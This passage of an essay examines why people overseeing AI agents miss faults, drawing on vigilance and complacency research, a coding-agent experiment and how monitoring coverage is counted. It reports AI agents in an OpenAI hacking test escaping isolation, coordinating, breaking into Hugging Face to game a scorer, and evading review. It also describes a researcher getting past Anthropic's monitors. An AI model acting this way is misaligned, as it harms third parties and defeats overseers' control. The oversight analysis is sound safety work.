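In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed the explanation, arguing that people fall into a rhythm of answering "no" and press the key before they can stop themselves. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. In later experiments by Wolfe's group with harder images, many misses remained even though people could correct them. The effect also appears among professionals doing their ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often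 Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known cancers to a clinic's normal workload, and radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

A good monitor could reduce this problem for people who oversee agents. If most of the transcripts it discards are harmless, faults become more common among the ones people read. A monitor that raises many false alarms helps much less, because reviewers still spend most of their time closing harmless cases.

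### Is it rational to check less?

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that missing a fault doesn't prove that someone was complacent. Attention is limited, so even an ideal overseer would check a reliable machine less often and miss some of its faults. To prove complacency, an experimenter must show that people checked less than they should have. Similarly, some of what looks like fading attention in older vigilance research may be learning. *The vigilance decrement* cites Craig's reanalysis of 30 studies, in which people began by expecting too many signals and gradually adjusted their reports to match the true number.

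A simple calculation supports the objection. Suppose an engineer needs five minutes to check an agent's work, and four hours to repair a fault that goes undetected. Even if the check catches every fault, it saves time on average only when the chance of a fault exceeds 5 / 240, or about 2%. An engineer whose agent goes wrong in 1% of runs saves time by not checking every run.

The classic complacency experiment only partly fits this account. People did best with the gauges when they had nothing else to do, as they would if they allocated their attention sensibly. But sensible overseers would also watch a poor machine more closely than a good one. Among people whose computer had constant reliability, those who had to catch two faults per block did not differ significantly from those who had to catch seven. The whole experiment had only 24 people, however, so it could easily have missed a real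 difference.

Outside the laboratory, working out whether a check is worth the time depends on knowing how often the machine fails, and overseers learn this largely from the faults they catch. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 4% of runs, often enough to make checking worthwhile. An engineer who has started to skim and catches only a quarter of the faults sees a failure rate of 1%, and concludes that even skimming isn't worth the time. The engineer who saves five minutes by not checking may also not be the person who later spends four hours on the repair.

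People who check a machine less often catch a smaller share of its faults. This leads them to overestimate that share only if they don't lower their estimate of it too. An engineer who reads one run in five, and knows that this can catch at most about a fifth of the faults, may catch few of them but has not overestimated how many she catches.

### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge turned several of these problems into a general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because a machine can run it better than a person, then ask a person to notice when the machine runs it badly and take over. But people can't watch attentively for long when little happens, they can't easily judge decisions that a machine makes faster or from more information than they have, and their skills fade from lack of use. People therefore become less prepared to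 handle failures as the automation improves.

Bainbridge bases her claim about watching on vigilance research, but a decline of about 10 percent in half an hour is too small to support such a strong conclusion. Experiments on complacency and rare targets, most of them done later, support it better. An engineer can add an alarm to monitor the machine, but as Bainbridge pointed out, someone would still have to notice if the alarm failed.

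The evidence that skills fade is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and collect studies that link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost expertise. Some of these studies concern people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people who look for an agent's errors. In the technical report on flight simulation, people who took a task back after ten minutes of automation performed it as well as before, but this barely tests Bainbridge's claim because ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget how to steer.

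Even if every step of Bainbridge's argument holds, better automation can still leave fewer faults undetected. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors a year and its overseer catches 90 of them. Its replacement makes one error a year, and the overseer, now inattentive, has a 60% chance of catching it. The overseer catches a smaller share of errors, but the expected number missed each year falls from 10 to 0.4. The argument is a reason to distrust the overseer as a safeguard, especially if a single error could be disastrous, but it doesn't show that the old machine was safer. If the company still believes that its overseer catches 90% of errors, it will rely on the overseer too much.

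### What carries over to AI agents?

Unlike someone watching a pointer, someone reading an agent's transcript sets the pace, can go back, and finds something different in each run. The decline that Mackworth measured may therefore matter little to an engineer who reads one transcript, though it could well affect someone who reads flagged transcripts all afternoon. Complacency seems more likely to carry over, because engineers usually supervise agents alongside other work, and participants in the flight simulator became complacent when they had other tasks to do at the same time.

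People can also miss faults when agents ask permission before acting. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. Dangerous requests are also easy to miss because almost all requests are harmless.

The effect of agents' uneven performance is harder to predict. An agent may complete one task flawlessly and botch the next. In the flight simulator, people stayed alert when reliability varied, but anyone who looked at the gauge there could see a missed fault. An agent can describe a failure as smoothly as a success, so its user may never notice that its reliability varies. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that a chatbot's answer was accurate.

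Programmers take similar shortcuts with coding agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues, whose work Mitchell and colleagues summarise, found that experienced developers assumed an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Neither habit would catch an agent that deleted a failing test. These developers relied on the agent's own account of its work, much as the students in the simulated flight relied on the aid. A 2026 experiment with coding agents has since compared this kind of checking with what people catch and how well they think they did.

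*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes in more detail what people miss. For the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The scientists let each agent finish, then examine its output and records.

One task used video of fruit flies exposed to a light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across all the flies. It produced a tidy file with values inside the accepted range, and the scientists believed it had succeeded until they reviewed its steps and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The laboratory called the result "numerically right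 but methodologically wrong", since the same method would have given a false answer with a less typical fly.

These scientists are experts whose job is to find agents' mistakes, so people who just want an answer presumably check less. Passi and Singh report a few telling episodes but don't count how many faults the scientists caught or missed, so we can't tell how often such errors get through. They also assert that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. This agrees with Bainbridge, but their fieldwork doesn't measure it.

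Reviewing the steps takes far longer than reading the answer. Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them all, and could probably look up the answer sooner. Few users will read that much for every question, and judging by the calculation about five-minute checks, they would often be right not to.

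Some faults would escape even a patient reader. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher, Ryo, checks such work by plotting the left and right legs, which should move in alternation. But the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the legs still alternate on the plot. Gaube and colleagues list the detectability of errors separately from the overseer's ability to identify them, and this case shows why. Ryo could be rested, suspicious and free of other work and still see nothing wrong in the plot. To find the shift, Ryo would have to know that it can happen and compare the labels with the video frame by frame.

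## Do people know when their checking has failed?

Ryo's plot of the fly's legs looks much the same whether the labels are right or wrong, so it gives Ryo no more reason to doubt faulty labels than correct ones. If most missed faults are like this, overseers will feel about as confident when they have misjudged the work as when they have judged it well. In October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues published an experiment that tested this on people supervising a coding agent.

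### Correct, silently wrong and visibly wrong code

The researchers analysed data from 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person did six short tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or totalling a member's charges. For each task, they asked the agent to write one function, and could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent. The function had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

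The researchers decided what the agent would produce for six tasks. Its code was correct in two of them. In another two it had a blatant defect, such as returning an empty result, so the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. People did one task of each type in each of two rounds, and before the second round they saw how their first three solutions had actually performed.

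For perceived oversight, people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that each solution met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. For behavioural oversight, the researchers logged what people did to check the work. Effective oversight meant the person found and fixed the defect.

People fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. The rate varied widely by defect, from 1 person in 12 for code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes to 9 in 12 for a billing error, so the 39% applies to these six defects and not to programmers in general. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% and the six beginners fixed 17%, but these groups are small. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

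The logs show how far people got with each of the 71 silent defects:

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

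In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more than the compulsory checks. In five tasks, the proof of the defect was on the screen and the person misread it. Four people recognised a defect but failed to fix it, so the share of defects noticed, 45%, was slightly higher than the share fixed.

### How a check can miss a refund

Dissanayake and colleagues use the billing task to illustrate how a sensible check can fail. A member's total should include approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored both cancelled charges and refunds.

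Suppose a programmer receives this code and the compulsory checks pass. The programmer reruns the supplied example, which gives the right answer, and asks the agent to check its work, which turns up nothing. These checks are generic because they don't target any particular error. The programmer then runs a better test, with an approved charge of £50 and a cancelled charge of £20. The code handles cancellations correctly, so it returns the right total, £50, and the programmer hands the function over. Testing an approved charge of £50 with a refund of £50 would have exposed the defect, because the code would have returned £50 instead of zero.

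One participant described the same reasoning in an interview, saying that when the test cases and the required checks both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Another had copied the instructions into a prompt and asked the agent to handle edge cases. A third had the agent write the tests and then ran them. By contrast, a participant who found a defect had noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, and tested that.

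Asking an agent to check its own work is a weak test if it has misunderstood the task, because it may repeat the misunderstanding. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models repeatedly on 50 software repair tasks. On some tasks, all five of an agent's repairs looked plausible but none worked. These tasks accounted for 68% of the failing runs of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Newer models fail less often, but the result shows that silent defects also arise when researchers haven't planted them.

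### Why confidence carried so little information

People missed or failed to fix 43 silent defects, but rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of those cases (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, at 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second. A manager who saw only these ratings could not have picked out the faulty code.

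Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found much the same when 86 programmers did a smaller task, judging whether assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. The programmers judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

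Whether the people supervising the agent were too confident depends on which tasks we count. The six tasks produced 214 usable outcomes. If every task without a silent defect ended in working code, then 171 of the 214 solutions (80%) were right. Someone who felt 80% sure of every solution would have been well calibrated over the whole session, but would have had no idea which 43 were wrong. Psychologists call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination, and treat it separately from calibration. Because a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, the experiment can't show exactly how inflated people's confidence was, but it is much better evidence that their confidence didn't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

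People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better sign of whether they had fixed a silent defect. The ratings averaged 4.14 when they had and 3.49 when they hadn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. Ten of the 16 gave that task the higher rating, and four rated both the same.

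People can remember how many extra tests they ran, so they have a basis for rating their own thoroughness. To know whether the code meets every requirement, they would need to know about any defects they missed. But thoroughness ratings were informative only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person, because people use rating scales differently. Someone who usually answers 5 may check no more than someone who usually answers 3. A company could therefore learn something when a reviewer's rating drops below their own average, but little from ranking its reviewers by how thorough they say they are.

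Time was a clearer sign of whether a check had succeeded. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer the successful checks took. The successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that counted time without keystrokes as idle would have rated them as less diligent. Eye movements and heart rate, recorded with smart glasses and a watch, didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

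### How long does a visible failure keep people alert?

In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI recalled being "snapped" out of inattention when a chatbot cited an article that didn't exist. There was a similar pattern in the experiment, where people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a blatant one, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. A single correct task may have been enough to make people complacent again.

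That second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were far harder than others. The researchers call the result suggestive. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but the adjustment can't do much with so few people. Across all tasks, people fixed roughly four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already met a blatant one in that round, so any benefit from the visible failure was short-lived.

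### Missed faults leave no trace

Like the people watching gauges in the flight simulator, engineers see the faults they catch but usually not the ones they miss. So they mostly experience successes, however good or bad they are at checking.

Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of faults and never hears about the rest. By the time they have caught 20, they have missed about 30, but their own record shows 20 successes and no failures. One standard way to estimate a success rate from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to it. With *c* catches and no known misses, the estimate is:

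(c + 1) / (c + 2)

The reviewer's estimate of their own catch rate rises from 50% to 83% after four catches and 95% after twenty, but their actual catch rate is still 40%.

In practice some missed faults do come to light, for instance when a customer complains. If the reviewer really catches a share *r* of faults, and a share *s* of the misses surfaces later, the apparent rate over a long period is:

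r / (r + s(1 − r))

A reviewer who catches 40% of faults appears to catch 87% if a tenth of the missed faults later surface, and 57% if half do. The apparent rate is accurate only if every missed fault surfaces. Those that surface are also likely to be the conspicuous ones, so the reviewer learns least about the faults that are hardest to notice.

This argument assumes that people take their record at face value, but a thoughtful reviewer might not. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. People can even exaggerate how often a machine fails. According to Skitka, in *Automation*, the students who had a computer aid in the simulated flight believed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Although they knew that it missed some events, they didn't know when to check for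 them, and they still relied on it too much.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't learn the correct answer. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. Half the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth conversation, the researchers picked a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and had the AI argue against that answer.

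| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 67% gave in | 21% gave in |
| Students who didn't | 38% gave in | 48% gave in |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not clearly protect the students, since the difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, students without feedback did rate the always-wrong AI as wrong more often than the always-right one, yet on the last question they followed both about 90% of the time. Some of them seem to have suspected that the AI was wrong but followed it anyway.

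Feedback also had a drawback, because students who learned that the AI had been right four times were the most likely to give up their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. An engineer whose agent has a long record of real success is in a similar position, though the researchers had told the students' AI to be persuasive, and nobody asked the students to look for its faults. The experiment also measured people's trust in the AI rather than in their own checking. It therefore supports the missing-feedback argument's claim that people don't correct themselves without outside information better than its claim that their confidence in their own checking grows.

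### Mistaking what code does for how it works

Reading an agent's explanation can create a different kind of confidence. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in which people rated how well they understood how everyday things such as zips and can openers work. After writing step-by-step causal explanations of some of them, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

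According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one likely cause is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. A coding agent's summary can cause this confusion. A programmer who reads that a function "reconciles charges, refunds and cancellations" knows what the function is for, and may feel that they also know how it handles a refund.

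Explanations of AI have produced similar results. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which participants felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. Kaufman and Murali added comments to some of their assertions, describing in English what the code required. Overall, the comments didn't help. Comments that misdescribed the assertion, or described it too loosely or too strictly, led to less accurate judgments than exact comments. These inexact comments also raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5, compared with no comment.

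The illusion can't explain every miss, because some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that their understanding was limited and decided it was good enough. One admitted to understanding the expected output "but not all of the implementation", and accepted the code anyway. Another checked less because the tasks felt low-stakes.

Research on overconfidence suggests why a few passing tests can convince a programmer that code works. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed that people give more weight to evidence for the answer they have chosen than to evidence against it, either while searching their memory or when reviewing what they found. A programmer who already thinks the code probably works will find plenty of support in a row of passed checks. The reasons to doubt it lie in tests nobody has run, which are much harder to bring to mind.

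Studies disagree about whether working with AI makes people worse at judging themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who were more confident before a task performed better on it, and that receiving AI advice didn't weaken this link. However, their confidence afterwards was unrelated to how well they had done, and an overseer who signs off finished work is also judging after the fact. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overrated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. An overconfident reviewer might therefore ignore a monitor's correct warning as well as trust an agent's faulty code.

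### What happens when people try to fix this?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is roughly true of instructions. Skitka had 144 students work in a flight simulator, alone or in pairs, with a computer aid that sometimes failed to announce an event and sometimes recommended the wrong action. Skitka detected no effect from displaying the word "Verify" beside each recommendation, telling people they must verify, or giving them a partner to help watch the gauges.

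Teaching people about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced only one kind. People with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce. A wrong recommendation gives a trained person something to check, but nothing prompts them to look when the aid stays silent.

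Experiencing an aid's failures seems to work better than being warned about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half the students, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

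In the test that followed, the aid worked perfectly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, the rates were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from a single missed alarm what they had not learned from the warning. Each group had only about a dozen students, but the first difference is hard to attribute to chance.

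What the students learned also didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of all the students acted on it, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of those students had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. The reverse also held in an earlier experiment by Manzey's group, where students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more closely but didn't watch any harder for missed alarms. An engineer who has learned to look for deleted tests may therefore be no better at noticing an ignored refund. If so, a company would need to expose its reviewers to each type of failure it worries about.

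Attempts to make people accountable have had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held professional pilots accountable in simulated flights and found no significant effect on their performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the researchers had held them accountable. Accountability may work when an aid fails often enough for people to notice, but that would be little help with an agent that rarely fails.

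Another approach is to make people think about the problem before they see the machine's answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that in experiments with decision aids, this reduced overreliance but demanded more effort. Before running the agent on the billing task, a programmer might write down that a charge and an equal refund must come to zero. This would take a minute and expose the defect. But a reviewer who did this for every requirement of every task would lose much of the time the agent was meant to save.

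*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned screen for reviewing the work of a web-browsing agent. The new screen listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people used both the old and new versions to judge whether the agent's answers were right. They found errors faster with the new version, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference of two answers out of 48.

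When reviewers wrongly accepted an answer, however, their average confidence was higher with the new display, rising from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. The display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence. The study had so few participants that the size of the increase is very uncertain, but a display that makes reviewers more confident without making them more accurate would lead them to overestimate even further how much they can see.

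If missing feedback is the cause, giving people feedback should be the most direct remedy. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000), feedback on people's performance reduced their overconfidence. Dissanayake and colleagues found no such improvement. After seeing their first-round results, people fixed nearly twice as many silent defects, but their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09, and the researchers detected no improvement in how well confidence distinguished good solutions from bad ones.

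After seeing the results, participants were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory checks, but their tests more often targeted a real requirement, and they recognised defects in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice may explain some of this improvement, because all of them saw the results and had already done three tasks. One participant reported feeling sure of all three solutions, then learning that one had failed and suspecting a trap from then on.

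A single set of results on three tasks is very little feedback, and more might have improved people's calibration. More feedback would be hard to provide at work, where nobody knows the right answers in advance unless someone has planted the faults. Even then, a programmer who scores two out of three learns how often their checking fails, which should lower their confidence in general, but not which requirement the next function will break.

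## Why can 99.9% monitored still leave a large blind spot?

Monitors don't get bored, and they can read far more transcripts than a company's staff could. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend. Four months later, hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own. The March figure may still have been accurate, because the agents were taking a test, and tests weren't part of the internal coding traffic.

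### What did the 99.9% cover?

The figure covered coding agents used inside OpenAI. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored. Most of that came from bespoke or local setups, which might include an agent that an engineer has built on a laptop. OpenAI disclosed this gap and said it was working to close it.

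The 99.9% is a share of the activity that OpenAI counted, which excludes most models in training, models taking evaluations (tests of what they can do), and everything customers do with OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on its most advanced models, both in internal use and in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI considered these the riskiest workloads and did not monitor all other runs in which a model used tools.

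OpenAI's later technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes the earlier focus more narrowly, as internal coding "rather than research workloads". The two accounts don't quite agree on how much training OpenAI monitored, but according to both, some research activity went unread.

To get from one category to the whole, we multiply the coverage of each category by its share of all activity and add up the results. Suppose a company's agents do 70% of their work in internal coding, 20% in training and 10% in evaluations. Monitors read 99.9% of the coding, half of the training and none of the evaluations:

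0.70 × 99.9% + 0.20 × 50% + 0.10 × 0% ≈ 80%

The company can truthfully announce 99.9% while a fifth of its agents' activity goes unread.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) gives an outside estimate that OpenAI was monitoring roughly 75% to 94% of its internal agent traffic up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the same range and notes that the exercise did not establish how much traffic OpenAI monitored after it expanded the system.

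This estimate puts the unmonitored share of agent traffic at between 6% and 25%, or 60 to 250 times the 0.1% that a careless reader of the March announcement might have expected. It doesn't refute the March figure, because it covers agents in general and a later date, but it shows how much the choice of denominator can matter.

Coverage also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose 99 agents each produce a transcript of 10,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and one agent works for days and produces 10 million. A monitor that reads the 99 short transcripts covers 99% of the runs but only 9% of the tokens. Agents have the most time to go wrong in long runs, so counting runs can make coverage look better than it is.

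### Twelve hundred agents and no monitor

The test that led to the break-in is called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given software with a known weakness and has to prove that an attacker could exploit it. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test with some safeguards switched off. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no access to one another or to the open internet.

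Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and by 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

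The agents seem to have been trying to cheat. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they hoped that data on Hugging Face would reveal how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. They wrote this openly in their chains of thought, but OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring wasn't running on these evaluations.

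OpenAI's technical report dates the main signals, here in Coordinated Universal Time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training posts the first known message to other agents |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet. A team at OpenAI notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
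| 5 July | After the shared service crashes, a second alert leads responders to find that it has been compromised. They take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. OpenAI gets in touch, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
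| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI. Five and a half hours later, staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved, tells Hugging Face, and then tells the public |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking the victim about an attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until three days later.

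Missing coverage was only part of the problem. People at OpenAI noticed something wrong three times before the break-in, and the responders on 27 June identified the message board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were still unaware of the board or its importance in early July. These are failures at the last of the five stages, where a person has to judge a flag correctly. OpenAI acknowledges some early signals could have led to a faster response.

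The on-call staff could easily have misread their alert. It came from a security tool that had detected suspicious network activity, which one would expect from agents taking a hacking test. A chain-of-thought monitor could have shown them why the agents were doing it.

OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible, because agents began using the new message board about two and a half days before the first Hugging Face server exposed internal data, which would have given a monitor plenty to read. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident closely and revising its monitoring, and an attack is easier to recognise once you have seen it. Given what happened on 27 June, an earlier page also wouldn't have guaranteed that the activity stopped earlier. OpenAI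 has since changed the rule, and now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false.

### Why a small unread share can hold most of the trouble

Activity usually goes unread for a reason, and the same reason may make it more or less dangerous than the rest. If the unread 0.1% were a random sample, it would contain only about 0.1% of the bad actions and would hardly matter.

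Suppose a share *u* of all activity is unmonitored, and bad actions are *r* times as common there as elsewhere. The share of all bad actions that falls in the unmonitored part is:

ur / (ur + 1 − u)

| Unmonitored share | Bad actions equally common | 10 times as common | 100 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |

After the incident, OpenAI gave models ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and found that this setup could make them over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. The agents in the incident had worked without those protections or a chain-of-thought monitor. If a company's unmonitored tests made up 1% of its agents' activity and the same ratio held, those tests would contain about half of all such attacks.

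That ratio comes from preliminary experiments on one kind of misbehaviour in one unusual test, so it shouldn't be applied to agents in general. But it illustrates how the same decision can create both problems. OpenAI removed safeguards from the evaluation to see the models' full abilities and treated it as a contained research exercise, which is also why the main monitoring effort didn't cover it.

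Trouble was also concentrated within the test. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these 198 included 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. A monitor that read every run on the other 700 tasks would have covered 78% of all tasks but only 7% of those discussed on the board. Such a gap could arise unintentionally if a team monitors the tasks it knows to be working properly and sets the broken ones aside to fix later.

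Unread activity can also be safer than average. A company that can't monitor everything should start with whatever it considers most dangerous, and if it judges the risks correctly, *r* will be below 1. OpenAI tried to do this by concentrating its monitoring on internal use and advanced training runs, but it misjudged which activity was dangerous and how well isolation would hold. Those are serious errors, but they differ from believing that its monitors were reading the evaluations.

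The March announcement is weak evidence that OpenAI overestimated its coverage, because OpenAI named the kind of traffic it had counted and said what was missing. Readers would be badly wrong to take the figure as a promise about all of OpenAI's agents, but they could easily do so because the percentage is easier to remember than the phrase "internal coding traffic."

### How activity drops out of coverage

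OpenAI's evaluations were never in the denominator. Activity can also slip away from inside a category that the overseer believes it has covered.

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from mid-February to mid-March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. The companies supplied some of the evidence. For a more direct test, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and tried to get past its monitors. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes the assignment as three weeks of pretending to be "an evil Claude".

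The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort, but METR says they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming. Unlike a person, who can plan in private, today's models do much of their planning in the chain of thought. METR therefore concluded that models at the time would have found it very hard to evade the monitors as he did. So a monitor that reads only an agent's actions may cover 100% of runs and still miss the most revealing part of each.

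The subagent gap described earlier, which METR found at Anthropic, may not show up in a coverage figure. Imagine 100 agents that each start four subagents. If the monitor reads only the 100 main agents' transcripts and the company counts only those, the company will report 100% coverage even though the monitor has read 100 of the 500 transcripts.

Readers can't tell from the Frontier Risk Report which of the four companies has the widest monitoring coverage, because METR let them redact or anonymise non-public information and tried not to invite comparisons. METR also let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so outsiders can't know whether another company left. A company with embarrassing gaps would have had more reason to leave, so the report may make monitoring look a little better than it is. METR disclosed all of this itself and explained that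 it depends on good relations with the companies.

Agents sometimes remove their own work from review. Transluce, an AI research lab, studied 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions from its own staff and a public dataset called SWE-chat. It had an AI model judge each transcript against written criteria, then had another model argue against every verdict of severe misconduct. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, an agent had severely weakened or evaded some form of review without the user's permission. Transluce counted a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

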